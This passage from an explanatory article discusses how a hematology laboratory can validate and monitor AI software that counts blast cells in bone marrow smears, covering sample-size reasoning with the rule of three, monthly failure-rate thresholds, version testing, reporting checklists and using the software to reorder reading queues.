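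Scanning the same slide repeatedly shows how much the result varies by chance. A laboratory could choose ten slides, including several with blasts near 5% and 20% and one from a patient with myeloma, and scan each five times on different days. It could also stain a second smear from each marrow sample with another batch of stain. If repeat scans of the first smear agree but the second smear gives a different result, the difference probably comes from the stain or the smear.

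Counting 440 samples manually would take one person nearly 200 hours, based on the 26 minutes per count that unassisted hematologists needed in the ISRCTN study. The routine samples need a manual count anyway, and hospitals with the same system could share the counting of the rest. But each hospital should test the system with its own stain and scanner.

### How many leukemias are enough?

Suppose the software misses a fraction q of leukemias. The chance that it misses none in a test of n patients is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with such a result, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

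(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This shortcut is known as the rule of three. The next table gives exact values, and shows how much a single miss changes them.

| Leukemias tested | Highest plausible miss rate, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate, one missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
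| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Software that has missed none of 30 leukemias could still have a true miss rate of almost one in ten. A laboratory that sees 50 new acute leukemias a year would need six years of patients to bring that upper limit down to 1%. (The two-sided intervals used for earlier results are a little wider. Their upper limit is about 3.7 ÷ n, or roughly 12% for 30 patients.)

The rule applies separately to each disease. A test on 60 leukemias that includes only three cases of APL provides almost no information about how well the software detects APL. *Rapid screening of acute promyelocytic leukaemia in daily batch specimens* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that APL makes up about 15% of AML, so a hospital would need about 200 patients with AML to find 30 with APL. Only a group of hospitals could do this test properly. A single hospital should assume that its software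 can miss APL, even if the local test went well.

Near a cutoff, the share of patients whom both counts place in the same category is a poor measure of agreement, because chance alone causes many disagreements. Two perfect 500-cell counts of a marrow with 18% blasts fall on opposite sides of the 20% cutoff about 23% of the time. The average difference between the software's count and the reference count is more informative. If individual differences have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, 30 samples give the average to within about 1.4 points. A few dozen samples can therefore show that the software regularly undercounts blasts by two points, but they can't show that it rarely misses a leukemia.

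### After the software goes into use

Regulators require manufacturers to do some monitoring, but a manufacturer can't tell when a hospital starts using a new batch of stain. The laboratory can track a few numbers every month, such as the share of scans that fail, the average percentage of each cell type, and how many labels reviewers change.

Suppose 8% of slides normally have no usable count, as in Rome, and the laboratory scans 60 a month. It expects about five failures. A common rule is to investigate when the rate exceeds the usual one by three standard errors:

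0.08 + 3 × √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 60) = 0.185

That is 12 or more failures in a month. The rule gives few false alarms, but it is slow to detect a real increase. If the failure rate doubled to 16%, the laboratory would reach 12 failures in only about one month in four. A small laboratory should therefore also look at the figures over several months.

If reviewers correct fewer labels over time, the software may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped looking carefully. A laboratory can tell which by having someone recount a random sample of smears each month with the software's labels hidden.

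The laboratory should log every serious disagreement, with the software version, stain batch, original count, corrected count, microscope count and final diagnosis. After a few months, the log may show a pattern that is not visible in any single case, such as blasts being missed in monocytic leukemia or with one batch of stain.

Each new software version needs its own test. The laboratory can keep the images from its first validation, run the new version on them, and review every patient whose result changes. Shean and Rets give a size of about 1.5 gigabytes per slide image and a price of $207 a month for 9 terabytes of instant-access storage. At that rate, storing 400 slides would cost about $14 a month, though the bill would grow each month if the laboratory kept every slide indefinitely. Old images can't reveal a fault in the scanner, so the laboratory should also rescan a few of the glass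 slides.

Staff also need to know in advance when to go back to the microscope. Sensible triggers are a failed or crowded scan, fewer than 300 cells, a blast percentage within a few points of a cutoff, any suspicion of APL, and a result that doesn't fit the blood count or flow cytometry. The laboratory should decide what would make it stop using the software. One missed APL is probably reason enough to stop until someone finds the cause.

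More complete reporting would make some of this local work easier. A 2024 review of 65 randomized trials of medical AI, cited in *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care*, found that trials often failed to report which version of the software they had tested. STARD-AI, a 2025 extension of the standard checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies, covers the AI system, its data, how researchers tested it, and possible bias against groups of patients. CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI are the equivalent checklists for trial reports and trial protocols. For marrow software, the most useful details would be the number of patients with each type of leukemia, the count before correction, and every sample that failed.

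### The cost of waiting

A laboratory with several hematologists can spend months on such tests, but in other places the delay may harm patients. Xiao and colleagues cite early death rates of 17% to 40% in APL. Ghete and colleagues warn that the shortage of trained staff could become a bottleneck in routine care. The manual alternative isn't always good either. Ogata and colleagues report that heavily diluted smears are common in Japan and that many hematologists overlook the problem.

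The case for using imperfect software is strongest when it only changes the order in which a hematologist reads the smears. Suppose 100 smears are waiting, ten of them show acute leukemia, and a hematologist can read 20 a day. In random order, a leukemia smear is about 50th in line on average. If the software flags nine of the ten leukemia smears and 14 others, and the hematologist reads these 23 first, the nine are read nearly two days sooner on average. The leukemia smear that the software missed moves back to about 62nd on average and is read roughly half a day later.

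That seems a good trade, and a hospital could reasonably make it after a much smaller local test than it would need before trusting the blast count. But the trade is only good if the hematologist still reads the other 77 smears. If new flagged cases keep pushing those back, the missed patient could wait weeks, so the laboratory needs a time limit for reading every smear.

Evidence is especially scarce from places with the fewest experts. *AI-Supported Digital Microscopy Diagnostics in Primary Health Care Laboratories* found only 22 suitable studies among 3,403 papers. Thirteen were on detecting parasites and four were on blood cells. A clinic without a hematologist can't produce the manual counts needed to test the software locally. It could send scanned smears to a distant hospital for counting, along with some of the glass slides, since a blurred scan could mislead the software and the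 distant expert in the same way.
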